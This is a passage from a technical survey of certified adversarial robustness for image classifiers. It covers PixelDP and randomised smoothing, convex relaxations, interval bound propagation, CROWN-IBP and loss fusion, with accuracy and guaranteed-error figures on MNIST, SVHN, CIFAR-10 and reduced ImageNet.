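The amount of noise depends on the radius L for which the network is built and on the sensitivity Δ of the layers below the noise. The sensitivity is the most that the output of those layers can change for each unit of change in the image. For a 2-norm attacker PixelDP uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation

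σ = Δ·L·√(2 ln(1.25/τ))/κ

and this formula is valid for κ up to 1. With the values above, σ is about 2.5 times ΔL. A network built for L = 0.1, with noise added straight to the image, has to recognise pictures whose pixel values run from 0 to 1 under noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. For a 1-norm attacker, who has a budget for the sum of the absolute changes, Laplace noise can take the place of Gaussian noise.

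σ is fixed once the network is trained, but the test works at any radius. Halving the radius halves κ, and the condition becomes p > 2.72q + 0.13. The scores of 0.8 and 0.2 that failed at L now pass, so the prediction has a certificate at L/2. Lecuyer and colleagues computed the largest radius at which each prediction passes. Their certified accuracy at a given radius is the fraction of predictions that are correct and pass at that radius.

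The restriction on κ limits these radii. Even if the correct class gets a score of 1 on every noisy copy, the formulas allow a certificate only up to about 1.45L, whatever the value of τ. Certifying against larger attacks therefore requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. Part of this weakness comes from the proof technique. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gave a tighter analysis that no longer involved differential privacy, and so renamed the method randomised smoothing.

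### Why the rest of the network can be any size

Anything computed from the output of a differentially private procedure is also differentially private, with the same κ and τ. This property is called post-processing, and it applies to everything above the noise layer, so the certificate holds however many layers there are and whatever they compute. They can include batch normalisation and the skip connections of a residual network (ResNet), which let some values bypass a few layers, provided that no connection bypasses the noise layer.

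The layers below the noise need a bound on their sensitivity, so Lecuyer and colleagues recommended adding the noise early. If it is added directly to the image, the sensitivity Δ is 1. If it is added after the first convolution, which is linear, the 2-norm sensitivity is the largest singular value of the layer's matrix. They corrected the weights after each training step to keep this value near 1. The correction was approximate and the true value could be well above 1, so they reduced the certified radii accordingly.

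Further up the network, the sensitivities of successive layers multiply, and some layers, such as batch normalisation, have no convenient sensitivity bound. Image standardisation, which rescales each picture to zero mean and unit variance, causes the same problem because an attacker can reduce the picture's variance, which shrinks the divisor and magnifies the perturbation. Lecuyer and colleagues removed standardisation from their CIFAR-10 network and found that its accuracy without any defence increased.

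The defence hardly slows training. A step for the wide ResNet used on CIFAR-10 took 0.65 seconds without the defence and at most 0.66 seconds with it.

PixelDP makes prediction much slower. Nobody can calculate the expected scores of a deep network exactly, so PixelDP estimates them from repeated runs and puts a confidence interval around each estimate. The test then uses the lower end of the top class's interval and the upper ends of the other classes' intervals. About 300 runs were typically enough to certify an image, which took 0.42 seconds, or 42 times as long as a single run. At that rate, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 take a little over an hour. Picking the top class without a certificate needed only about 25 runs.

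The resulting certificate holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and more runs can bring this as close to certainty as the user likes. The parameter τ adds no further risk. In privacy work, it acts as a small chance that the guarantee fails. Here, it can shift the average of a score between 0 and 1 by at most τ, and the robustness condition already includes this shift.

### ImageNet through an autoencoder

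For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues did not change the structure of Inception-v3, a large image classifier from Google. They put the noise layer inside an autoencoder, a network that tries to reproduce its input image, and placed the autoencoder in front of Inception-v3. Inception-v3 then works on the reconstructed image, so the whole classifier is post-processing. This made the experiment possible with limited computing resources.

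They trained networks for up to four values of L on each dataset. The table gives clean accuracy. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

| Network built for | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| L = 0.03 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 73.4% | not reported |
| L = 0.1 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
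| L = 0.3 | 98.2% | 79.6% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| L = 1.0 | 11% | 28.2% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 37.7% |

At L = 1.0, the MNIST network's accuracy is close to chance. For CIFAR-10 at the same L, the paper's text gives 37.7%, but its table gives 44.3%.

On ImageNet, the network built for L = 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% against 2-norm attacks smaller than 0.09, and the network built for L = 0.3 had 40% at radius 0.2. No certified defence had previously produced results on a dataset of that size. But the radii were small. Changing a single colour value by 23 of its 255 steps is enough to produce a 2-norm perturbation of 0.09. Converted to the infinity norm, 0.09 is less than a tenth of one step, so it gives no infinity-norm guarantee for ordinary image files, where colour values change in whole steps.

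The defended networks resisted actual attacks much larger than those their certificates covered, though this resistance was measured rather than proven. A 2-norm attack of size 0.5 cut the accuracy of undefended Inception-v3 to 11%, while the version with L = 0.1 stayed above 60%. At size 1.5, accuracy was 0% for the undefended network, 30% for the L = 0.1 version and above 39% for the L = 0.3 version.

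### PixelDP against RobustOpt on SVHN

On SVHN, Lecuyer and colleagues compared RobustOpt's small convolutional network with a PixelDP ResNet. The table also gives each architecture's accuracy without a defence; for RobustOpt's network, this figure comes from Wong and Kolter's experiments.

| SVHN | PixelDP | RobustOpt |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy with no defence | 96.3% | 84.0% |
| Clean accuracy with the defence | 93.1% | 79.6% |
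| Under a 2-norm attack of 0.5 | above 55% | below 20% |
| Under an infinity-norm attack of 0.015 | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Under an infinity-norm attack of 0.03 | 22.8% | 32.7% |
| Radius at which it certifies about 59% | about 0.1 in the 2-norm | 0.01 in the infinity norm |

The PixelDP paper calls RobustOpt an L = 0.1 network in one place, which looks like a mistake. 79.6% is the clean accuracy of the SVHN network that Wong and Kolter trained at 0.01, and the PixelDP paper's appendix also gives the radius as 0.01.

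Most of the gap in clean accuracy, which is 13.5 percentage points, comes from the difference between the networks. Without any defence, the ResNet is already 12.3 points ahead of the small network. PixelDP lowers the ResNet's accuracy by 3.2 points, and convex-relaxation training lowers the small network's by 4.4. These losses are fairly close, but the two defences give different kinds of guarantee. PixelDP's loss also depends on how much noise it uses. At L = 0.3, its clean accuracy on SVHN drops to 79.6%, the same as RobustOpt's.

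RobustOpt's network was small because its training method could not yet handle one like the ResNet, so the gap can't be dismissed as the result of an unfair choice of network. Anyone who wanted a certified SVHN classifier in 2018 faced that limitation, and PixelDP offered higher clean accuracy. The result is evidence about which networks each method could use at the time, but it is little evidence of how accurate the two methods would be on the same network.

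### The attacks

The attacks were reasonable for 2018. Lecuyer and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test images, using an optimisation-based attack by Carlini and Wagner and a version of PGD for both norms. Noise makes gradients unreliable, so an attack on a randomised network may fail only because it follows bad gradients. They therefore averaged the gradient at each step over 20 noise draws in the Carlini–Wagner attack and around 10 in PGD, and restarted PGD about 15 times from slightly different points.

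The 2-norm result shows how little an infinity-norm certificate protects against a concentrated change. If an attacker spreads a 2-norm budget of 0.5 evenly over SVHN's 3,072 values, each value changes by only 0.009. That is inside RobustOpt's certified cube, so such an attack must fail on at least 59.3% of the test images. The attack that pushed accuracy below 20% must therefore have made larger changes to fewer values. RobustOpt was never trained against such changes, and its guaranteed 2-norm radius is only 0.01, a fiftieth of the attack's budget.

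Against infinity-norm attacks of radius 0.015, PixelDP leads by 1.7 points, but with 1,000 images the sampling error on that difference is about 2 points, so the two are practically level. At 0.03, RobustOpt leads by 9.9 points, far too much to be chance. Both radii exceed the 0.01 for which RobustOpt was trained. The mismatch between training and attack is even larger for PixelDP, because a perturbation that changes every value by 0.03 has a 2-norm of 1.66.

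Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the low scores in the table are more reliable than the high ones. RobustOpt is certainly weak at a 2-norm radius of 0.5, because a better attack could only lower its score. PixelDP's score of more than 55% might fall under a stronger attack, especially one with better estimates of the gradient. At an infinity-norm radius of 0.03, PixelDP has the low, reliable score, and RobustOpt's 32.7% might be too high. The PGD attack there was also fairly short, at about 16 steps by the paper's rule, compared with 100 in the 2-norm. Later attacks on certified networks are stronger evidence on this point than anything from 2018.

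Lecuyer and colleagues made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained network released by Mądry's group. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on clean images, 87.0% for PixelDP with L = 0.1 and 87.3% for the Mądry network, which helps separate the effect of the norm from that of clean accuracy. Under 2-norm attacks of size up to about 1.2, PixelDP was as accurate as the Mądry network or slightly more so. Under infinity-norm attacks, it was less accurate even at a small radius of 0.01, with 69% against the Mądry network's 77%. At 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy had fallen to zero, while the Mądry network's was still 22%.

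PixelDP thus had no lead at small infinity-norm radii over an opponent with the same clean accuracy. It probably did well against RobustOpt at those radii because its ResNet's clean accuracy was more than 13 points higher. The Mądry network had also been trained for the infinity norm, yet it did about as well as PixelDP under 2-norm attacks over most of the range. Infinity-norm training in general therefore cannot explain RobustOpt's collapse under a 2-norm attack. RobustOpt's small network, small training radius or relaxation may have contributed, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

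The paper also reports accuracy on only the images for which PixelDP could certify its prediction. With a required 2-norm radius of 0.05, PixelDP certified just over 60% of its predictions, and 93.9% of those were correct. Under attacks of size up to 1.1, its certified predictions were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the Mądry network's predictions. This is useful to anyone who can ignore the other images, but the comparison favours PixelDP because the Mądry network was scored on every image, including the hard ones. A fairer test would also have excluded the Mądry network's least confident 40% of predictions.

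### The certificates

The choice of norm matters most for the certified figures, which do not depend on the strength of any attack. RobustOpt was far ahead in the infinity-norm, and PixelDP in the 2-norm. RobustOpt certifies 59.3% of SVHN test images at an infinity-norm radius of 0.01. A 2-norm defence would need to certify that share at a radius of 0.56 to give the same guarantee by conversion. PixelDP with L = 0.1 reached a similar share only at about 0.1, a radius five to six times too small. RobustOpt's certificate converts to a 2-norm radius of 0.01, a tenth of PixelDP's.

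Even with more noise, none of the SVHN networks that Lecuyer and colleagues trained could have matched RobustOpt at 0.01 through a 2-norm certificate. With L = 0.3, the ceiling on PixelDP's certified radius is about 0.43, still below the required 0.56. With L = 1.0, the ceiling is high enough, but clean accuracy is 28.2%, and certified accuracy cannot exceed that.

Network size does not explain the shortfall either. On MNIST, both groups used networks with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer, although PixelDP's was wider. Lecuyer and colleagues reported Wong and Kolter's certified accuracy as 91.6% at an infinity-norm radius of 0.1 (the published version of Wong and Kolter's paper gives 94.2%). The equivalent 2-norm radius is 2.8, but PixelDP with L = 0.3 reached the same 91.6% only at a 2-norm radius of 0.19. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledged that PixelDP did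 not yet give strong infinity-norm bounds and called for a version designed for that norm.

At an infinity-norm radius of 0.01, the norm and radius RobustOpt was trained for, PixelDP was the more accurate of the two under the attacks that Lecuyer and colleagues ran. But RobustOpt had a proof for 59.3% of the images at that radius, while PixelDP with L = 0.1 had a proof for none, because its certificates convert to infinity-norm radii of at most 0.0026.

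The certificates and the scaling result are the best-supported findings from 2018. Noise could certify far larger networks than convex relaxations could handle, but only against small 2-norm changes, and the relaxation gave a much stronger infinity-norm guarantee even on a small network. The experiments do not support a general ranking of the two approaches, which would have required testing PixelDP on RobustOpt's small architecture or training a ResNet with convex relaxation. Training the ResNet this way was impractical until somebody found a way to obtain the bounds with less computation.

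## 2018–2020: larger networks, residual connections and a reduced ImageNet

Within months, Wong and Kolter wrote *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* with Frank Schmidt and Jan Hendrik Metzen of Bosch. The paper dealt with two obstacles to training a certified ResNet: the original derivation covered only networks whose layers form a single chain, and its computation grew with the square of the number of hidden units. Other researchers went back to plain interval arithmetic, which takes far less computation, and then combined intervals with linear relaxations. By 2020 these methods could train certified classifiers on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, though only on shrunken images and with low accuracy.

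### Bounds for networks with skip connections

In a residual network, the values that skip layers rejoin the main path by addition, so a layer can depend on several earlier layers:

zᵢ = Σ fᵢⱼ(zⱼ), summed over the earlier layers j

where fᵢⱼ is the contribution of layer j to layer i. The four researchers derived the dual network piece by piece for this general case. Each operation gets its own "dual layer", which has a rule for carrying the signal ν backwards and a penalty to subtract from the bound. For linear layers and ReLUs, these are the same pieces as in Wong and Kolter's original formula.

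The general recipe uses the conjugate of a function f, defined as

f*(y) = max over x of xᵀy − f(x)

Any upper bound on an operation's conjugate gives a valid dual layer, and a closer upper bound gives a tighter certificate. A skip connection appears in the dual network too, but in the opposite direction. If layer j feeds both the next layer and, through a skip connection, layer i, the two returning signals add up:

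νⱼ = Wⱼᵀνⱼ₊₁ + νᵢ

Software can assemble these pieces automatically for a new architecture, much as it assembles gradients. Batch normalisation also fits the scheme, because at test time it only scales and shifts each value by fixed amounts. However, it moves the inputs of the ReLUs towards zero, where the ReLUs are more likely to be unstable. The researchers found that it could help training converge but made the bounds looser.

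### Estimating the 1-norm with random numbers

The follow-up estimates the 1-norm of ν̂₁ with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with tails so heavy that it has no mean. This avoids a separate pass through the network for each input value.

If R₁ and R₂ are independent standard Cauchy numbers, then 3R₁ − 4R₂ has the same distribution as 7 times a single Cauchy number, and 7 is the 1-norm of (3, −4). The same holds for a list of any length. A standard Cauchy number has an absolute value below 1 exactly half the time, so the median absolute value of such a sum equals the 1-norm. With r independent random vectors,

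‖ν‖₁ ≈ median of |νᵀR₁|, …, |νᵀRᵣ|

The dual network is linear, so sending the r random vectors through it gives these products for all the units in a layer at once, without computing the separate entries of ν. The term for unstable ReLUs uses the sum of the positive entries of a list, which is half the 1-norm plus half the ordinary sum. Another set of random vectors estimates the 1-norm, and one extra vector gives the ordinary sum. Since r stays fixed as the network grows, the computation grows in proportion to the number of units. Most experiments used r = 50.

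If an estimate falls below the true norm, the resulting "bound" proves nothing, so the researchers used estimates only for training and computed the exact bounds at test time, when values don't need to be stored for gradients. For networks too large for the exact calculation, they also worked out a certificate that holds with high probability. The small MNIST network needs 6,572 estimates. To make all of them hold with 99% probability, the researchers would replace each one with the largest of ten estimates, each made from 200 random vectors, and raise it by 28%.

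In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units on a Titan X graphics card, while the projections handled 4.2 million units in just under a second. On MNIST, where exact training was still practical, using 50 projections raised the small network's guaranteed error only slightly, from 4.48% to 4.99%. Ten projections gave comparable results, and training took less than a minute per epoch.

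### Larger networks, mixed returns

The projections made it possible to train three sizes of network on CIFAR-10. The small network is Wong and Kolter's original design, with two convolutional layers. The large one has four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 units, and the ResNet has four residual blocks.

| CIFAR-10 network | Hidden units | Parameters | Seconds per epoch | Clean error, 2/255 | Guaranteed error, 2/255 | Clean error, 8/255 | Guaranteed error, 8/255 |
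|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 214,918 | 48 | 38.9% | 52.8% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Large | 62,464 | 2,466,858 | 466 | 31.3% | 46.6% | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| ResNet | 107,496 | 4,214,850 | 1,685 | 31.7% | 46.1% | 71.3% | 78.2% |

Training time and the number of hidden units both rose about tenfold from the small network to the large one. The ResNet took 3.6 times as long to train as the large network, with only 1.7 times as many units. Depth is a likely reason, since each additional ReLU layer adds another set of random vectors.

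At radius 2/255, all three networks improved greatly on the best earlier guaranteed error of 80%, and the large network beat the small one by 6 points. At 8/255, extra size helped little or not at all. The large network did worse than the small one, and its clean error of 80.6% was not far from the 90% of a classifier that gives every image the same label. The ResNet improved on the small network by one point but took 35 times as long to train. On MNIST, the large network likewise reduced the guaranteed error from 5.0% to 3.7% at radius 0.1 but raised it from 43.1% to 45.7% at radius 0.3.

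The bound has a built-in penalty on large weights that leaves much of a network's capacity unused, and this penalty grows with the radius. This fits the finding that the larger networks helped only at the small radii. Ordinary overfitting also played a part on MNIST. Widening a small network eightfold reduced its guaranteed error at radius 0.1 from 6.5% to 4.8%, but doubling the width again raised it to 5.3%.

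To counter the penalty, they trained a cascade of networks. The first network trains on all the images, the second only on those that the first cannot certify, and so on. At test time, the cascade uses the prediction of the first network that can certify its own. A cascade of ResNets lowered the guaranteed error at 2/255 from 46.1% to 36.4%, but raised the clean error from 31.7% to 35.9%.

Unlike the single-network figures, the 36.4% is not a proven limit. Suppose the first network cannot certify an image and the second certifies it as a cat. An attacker may be able to shift the image slightly so that the first network certifies it as a dog, and the cascade will then answer "dog". The second network's certificate covers its own prediction, but does not guarantee that the second network will still answer.

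The same training method works for the 2-norm, using normally distributed random vectors instead of Cauchy ones. The CIFAR-10 ResNet had a clean error of 38.8% and a guaranteed error of 48.0% at a 2-norm radius of 36/255, which matches an infinity-norm radius of 2/255 by volume. These errors are fairly close to its infinity-norm results. On MNIST, the large network's guaranteed error was 3.7% at an infinity-norm radius of 0.1 but 55.5% at the matched 2-norm radius of 1.58. Matching by volume therefore does not make the tasks equally difficult, so the similar CIFAR-10 results are not evidence that the two norms are equally easy to certify.

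### Interval bound propagation

Wong and Kolter had tried simple layer-by-layer bounds on a network with random weights and dismissed them. In 2018, Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev trained networks on such bounds in a system called DiffAI, short for differentiable abstract interpretation. Abstract interpretation, an established technique for checking computer programs, follows a whole set of possible values through a program at once.

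Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, took the simplest version of this idea, which uses only an interval for each unit, and found a way to train it well. They described the refined method again in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. Interval bound propagation, or IBP, stores each interval as a centre μ and a radius r:

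μ = (ℓ + u)/2,  r = (u − ℓ)/2

A linear layer with weights W and constants b changes them to

μ′ = Wμ + b,  r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of the interval gives the interval of its output. One sweep through the network with two multiplications per linear layer is enough to bound everything.

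In the earlier example with two hidden units, each unit's output interval has centre 1 and radius 1, so the margin 3.5 − h₁ − h₂ has centre 1.5 and radius 2. Its lower bound is again −0.5, so intervals cannot certify robustness here, although the linear relaxation can.

Training can avoid this loss by producing a different network. The margin 3.5 − 2·max(x₁, 0) has the same true minimum over the cube, 1.5, and interval arithmetic computes it exactly because there is only one hidden unit, so no two units can have conflicting worst cases. But this network ignores x₂, which the first network used. A network with tight intervals may have to compute a simpler function, which may classify less well.

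Gowal and colleagues tightened the bound at the last layer by applying intervals directly to the margin instead of to each class's score. Suppose one hidden unit h lies between 0 and 2, the correct class scores h + 1 and the rival scores h. The margin is always 1. With separate intervals, the correct class scores at least 1 and the rival at most 2, so the lower bound on the margin is −1. Subtracting the rival's weights from the correct class's first cancels h and gives the exact bound, 1.

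The training loss combines an ordinary part with a robust part:

loss = κ·(loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ)·(loss computed from the intervals)

Training starts with κ = 1 and a radius of 0. Over time κ falls to ½ and the radius rises to its target, which can be larger than the test radius. On MNIST, the networks with the lowest guaranteed error at radius 0.3 were trained at 0.4. The gradual increase in the radius proved necessary, and cross-entropy gave better guarantees than DiffAI's original loss, which penalised each rival class separately.

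On the small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 8.5 seconds, and the convex relaxation with 50 random projections took two minutes. IBP was therefore about 34 times faster than the relaxation and about 2.4 times faster than adversarial training.

### How much the intervals gained

Gowal and colleagues trained networks with both methods and checked them with a complete verifier. If the verifier did not finish an image within ten minutes, they used a linear relaxation instead. The table gives their lowest guaranteed error for each method.

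| Dataset and radius | Clean error, convex relaxation | Guaranteed error, convex relaxation | Clean error, IBP | Guaranteed error, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.1% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 13.5% | 26.9% | 1.7% | 8.1% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 18.1% | 38.0% | 14.8% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 36.0% | 50.0% | 29.8% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.0% | 79.2% | 50.5% | 68.0% |

The simpler bound gave clearly better results at the larger radii and matched the other at the smaller ones. At 2/255, the earlier ResNet still did better than both, with a guaranteed error of 46.1%. At 8/255, IBP lowered the best published guaranteed error for a single network from 78.22% to 67.96%.

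Two other changes contributed to that last improvement. Because IBP requires little computation, Gowal and colleagues could use a network with 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters, which they could not train with the convex relaxation. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), citing direct communication with Gowal's group, reports that the result also required an additional adversarial training loss on images attacked with PGD. Without this loss the guaranteed error was 72.91%, which reduces IBP's improvement over the ResNet at this radius from about 10 points to about 5.

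Training on interval bounds made them tight. On the CIFAR-10 network for a radius of 8/255, intervals alone guaranteed an error of at most 68.44%, and the complete verifier lowered this by less than half a percentage point. The intervals were looser on the network for 2/255, where the verifier lowered the guaranteed error from 55.88% to 49.98%. In a toy experiment on a network with three hidden layers of 100 units, similar to the one on which Wong and Kolter had found simple bounds useless, the intervals began very loose but came close to the true set of outputs within 800 training steps.

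### ImageNet at 64×64

Gowal and colleagues used IBP to train the first network with a meaningful infinity-norm guarantee on ImageNet. They shrank the images to 64×64 pixels but kept all 1,000 classes. The perturbation radius was 1/255. The network was a wide ResNet with 8 million parameters and 1.8 million hidden units, almost eight times as many units as their largest CIFAR-10 network.

| Training on 64×64 ImageNet | Clean error | Error under PGD | Guaranteed error |
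|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.8% | 100% | none obtained |
| Adversarial | 51.5% | 70.0% | none obtained |
| IBP | 84.0% | 90.9% | 93.9% |

The guaranteed error of 93.87% is well below the 99.9% error of a classifier that always gives the same answer, which is perfectly robust. Still, only about 6% of the test images had a correct, certified answer. The problem is clearer from the clean error, since ordinary training got about half of the unperturbed images right and IBP got 16%. A complete verifier was too slow for this network, so the guaranteed error was calculated from intervals alone, but complete verification could have lowered it by at most 3 points.

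### Deeper residual networks in DiffAI

In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) extended their DiffAI system to deeper architectures. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they trained an 18-layer ResNet, a 34-layer ResNet and DenseNet-100, which has 99 layers and many skip connections.

DiffAI can use hybrid zonotopes, which are more precise than boxes. Each value in the network is the sum of a centre, an independent error like the radius in IBP, and a weighted sum of error terms that several units share. In the two-unit example, the inputs are x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂, with both error terms between −1 and 1, so the hidden units receive e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. Separate intervals would allow both values to equal 2 at once, for a sum of 4. With shared terms, e₂ cancels and the sum is 2e₁, which is at most 2.

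The analysis has to carry every shared error term through the network, so tracking them all would take too much computation. Mirman and colleagues let the designer insert "abstract layers" that convert independent errors into shared ones, or merge shared errors back into independent ones. These layers change the bounds but not the network's predictions. On a 12-layer ResNet, a selective combination of these layers raised certified accuracy from 17.7% to 19.6%, but training took about 70% longer.

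The deeper networks also needed a different training schedule. With an IBP-style schedule, an 18-layer network with skip connections finished training at chance accuracy. Training succeeded when the system placed smaller boxes at random positions inside the permitted cube and gradually enlarged them. The table shows the best result for several architectures.

| CIFAR-10 network, 8/255 | Clean error | Guaranteed error |
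|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny, 12 layers | 59.8% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 67.7% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 64.9% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | 63.6% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-Large, 66 million parameters | 61.9% | 97.0% |

The smallest network had the best guarantee, but it was still about 9 points below that of IBP's convolutional network. Mirman and colleagues did not run IBP's own code for comparison, and they stopped training ResNet-Large after 100 epochs, so these figures do not isolate the effect of depth. Certified training could now run on a 99-layer network, but the guarantee did not improve.

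ResNet-Large's 97.0% error is worse than the 90% of a constant classifier. Its shortest path from input to output is longer than those of the other networks, because its skip connections bypass fewer layers. Mirman and colleagues suggested that ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 were easier to train because training could first produce a small robust network along their short paths. If so, their nominal depth overstates how deep a network the method could certify. Intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, which would explain why short paths help.

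### Combining intervals with one linear pass

Intervals are quick to compute but can make training unstable when they start very loose. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* introduced CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden units and a linear relaxation called CROWN for the final margins. CROWN works backwards through the network, much like Wong and Kolter's dual formula, but chooses the lower line for each unstable ReLU separately. The slope is 1 if u > −ℓ and 0 otherwise, which keeps the relaxation error small.

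Intervals bound the hidden units with very little computation, so the backward pass only has to run once for each rival class. In the two-unit example, intervals give the correct range of −2 to 2 for the inputs of both ReLUs, and one backward pass raises the bound on the margin from −0.5 to 0.5, which restores the certificate. In a deeper network, the intervals for later layers would be looser, and so would the final bound.

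Training starts with the linear bound on the margins because this tighter bound steadies the early stages, when the intervals are widest. It can then shift gradually to the interval bound. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN-IBP achieved a guaranteed error of 66.94% and a clean error of 54.0%, compared with 70.81% and 58.4% for IBP in the same group's experiments.

### Automatic bounds for any architecture

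Until 2020, researchers usually had to derive and program linear bounds by hand for each new type of network. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) automated this work in a software library called auto_LiRPA. The library treats a network as a graph whose nodes are operations such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. For each type of operation, it has a rule that bounds the result above and below by linear functions of the operation's inputs.

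The calculation begins at the output and moves back through the graph, replacing each node's value with the linear bounds from the rule. When a value feeds several later operations, as at the start of a skip connection, the algorithm first finishes all of those operations and adds up their contributions. Once only the network's inputs remain, it subtracts the most an attacker could gain, as for a linear classifier. The library could handle DenseNets, ResNeXts (ResNets whose blocks split into parallel branches) and Transformers, the architecture of modern language models.

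Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference in precision with a small network that has two layers of two ReLUs. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ may each move by up to 2 from the point (0, 1), and its output is

−2·max(4a − 2b, 0) + max(2a + b, 0)

with a = max(2x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−3x₁ + 4x₂, 0). Intervals bound the output between −56 and 32. The backward linear bounds are −42 and about 24.3. Solving the problem by hand gives a true range of −33 to about 18.9, so the linear bounds remove more than half of the slack in the intervals.

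### Loss fusion

One cost still rose with the number of classes. CROWN-IBP needs a backward pass for each class, which is acceptable for CIFAR-10's ten classes but not for 1,000. Xu and colleagues removed this factor by bounding the loss itself instead of the separate margins. With m for the margin against a rival, the cross-entropy loss is log S, where

S = 1 + Σ exp(−m), summed over the rivals

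S is a single number, so one backward pass can bound it. Because the exponentials are not linear, each is replaced with a straight line. IBP has already computed an interval for each margin m, and within that interval the curve exp(−m) stays below the line joining its ends. The replacement therefore gives an upper bound on S that is a linear function of the margins, which the backward pass treats as the network's only output. This method, called loss fusion, takes about the same time however many classes there are, apart from the small final layer.

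Fusion can also remove the slack from bounding each rival separately, because it bounds the whole sum under one perturbation. However, its straight lines add slack. In the two-unit example with one rival, IBP places the margin between −0.5 and 3.5. The line over that interval, combined with the linear lower bound of 0.5 on the margin, gives S ≤ 2.24 and a loss of at most 0.81. The loss bound is 0.47 without fusion and 0.97 with intervals alone. Xu and colleagues prove that fusion is at least as tight when both methods start from the same bounds on the margins, but they acknowledge that this condition usually fails in practice because fusion relies on the looser intervals.

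The saving is large when there are many classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they timed a training epoch for a seven-layer convolutional network on four GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards, using the largest batches that fit in memory.

| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22 | 1 |
| IBP | 57 | 2.6 times |
| Linear bounds without fusion | 4,344 | 196 times |
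| Linear bounds with fusion | 98 | 4.4 times |

Fusion raised the number of images that fitted in memory at once from 12 to 600. Without it, a DenseNet and a wide ResNet did not fit, even with a single image per card.

### Results on Tiny ImageNet and reduced ImageNet

Xu and colleagues trained four architectures with fused linear bounds and, for comparison, with IBP alone. The convolutional network has five convolutional layers with 64 to 128 filters each, a fully connected layer of 512 units and a final classification layer. This design later became the standard CNN7. For the larger datasets, they trained and tested on 56×56 crops of the 64×64 images.

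| Dataset, radius and network | Clean error | Error under PGD | Guaranteed error | Guaranteed error, IBP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, seven-layer network | 53.7% | 64.3% | 66.6% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, DenseNet | 56.0% | 65.1% | 67.6% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide ResNet | 53.9% | 64.4% | 67.8% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ResNeXt | 53.9% | 64.2% | 68.3% | 70.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, seven-layer network | 78.4% | 81.0% | 87.3% | 88.0% |
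| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, DenseNet | 78.0% | 80.5% | 85.4% | 86.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, wide ResNet | 72.2% | 79.5% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, ResNeXt | 78.6% | 79.8% | 87.0% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet at 64×64, 1/255, wide ResNet | 83.8% | 89.7% | 91.3% | not reported |

The linear bounds improved every guarantee, but only by 1 to 3 percentage points. On reduced ImageNet, the guaranteed error was 91.27%, down from 93.87% for the network that Gowal and colleagues had trained with interval bounds. Clean error hardly changed, at 83.8% compared with 84.0%.

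Architecture made only a small difference. On CIFAR-10, the plainest network had the best guarantee, and the three modern designs came within 2 points of it. On Tiny ImageNet, the wide ResNet was 3 points better than the plain network, so extra capacity helped on the harder dataset at a small radius.

All of these networks ended their training with interval bounds alone. On reduced ImageNet, the schedule had 100 epochs of ordinary training, 80 epochs over which the perturbation radius grew and interval bounds replaced the linear ones, and 60 epochs of pure interval bound propagation (IBP). Interval bounds also produced the final guarantees. The linear bounds therefore helped training reach a better network, but that network's robustness still had to be provable with interval bounds.

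### Full-size ImageNet after 2020

For training, the obstacles that Wong and Kolter had named in 2017 were mostly gone. Computation no longer grew with the square of the network's size and almost didn't depend on the number of classes, and software could derive the bounds for most architectures. Complete verifiers were still too slow for the largest networks, but those networks could be certified without them.

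Training on full-size ImageNet would have been possible but would have taken a lot of computation. The wide ResNet took about 600 seconds per epoch on Tiny ImageNet with four graphics cards. Images of 224×224 pixels have 16 times as many values as the 56×56 crops, and ImageNet has about 13 times as many training images. If training time grows in proportion, 240 epochs would take a little under a year on the same four cards, or about a week on 200. Memory would be tight, since the four cards together could hold only about seven images at a time.

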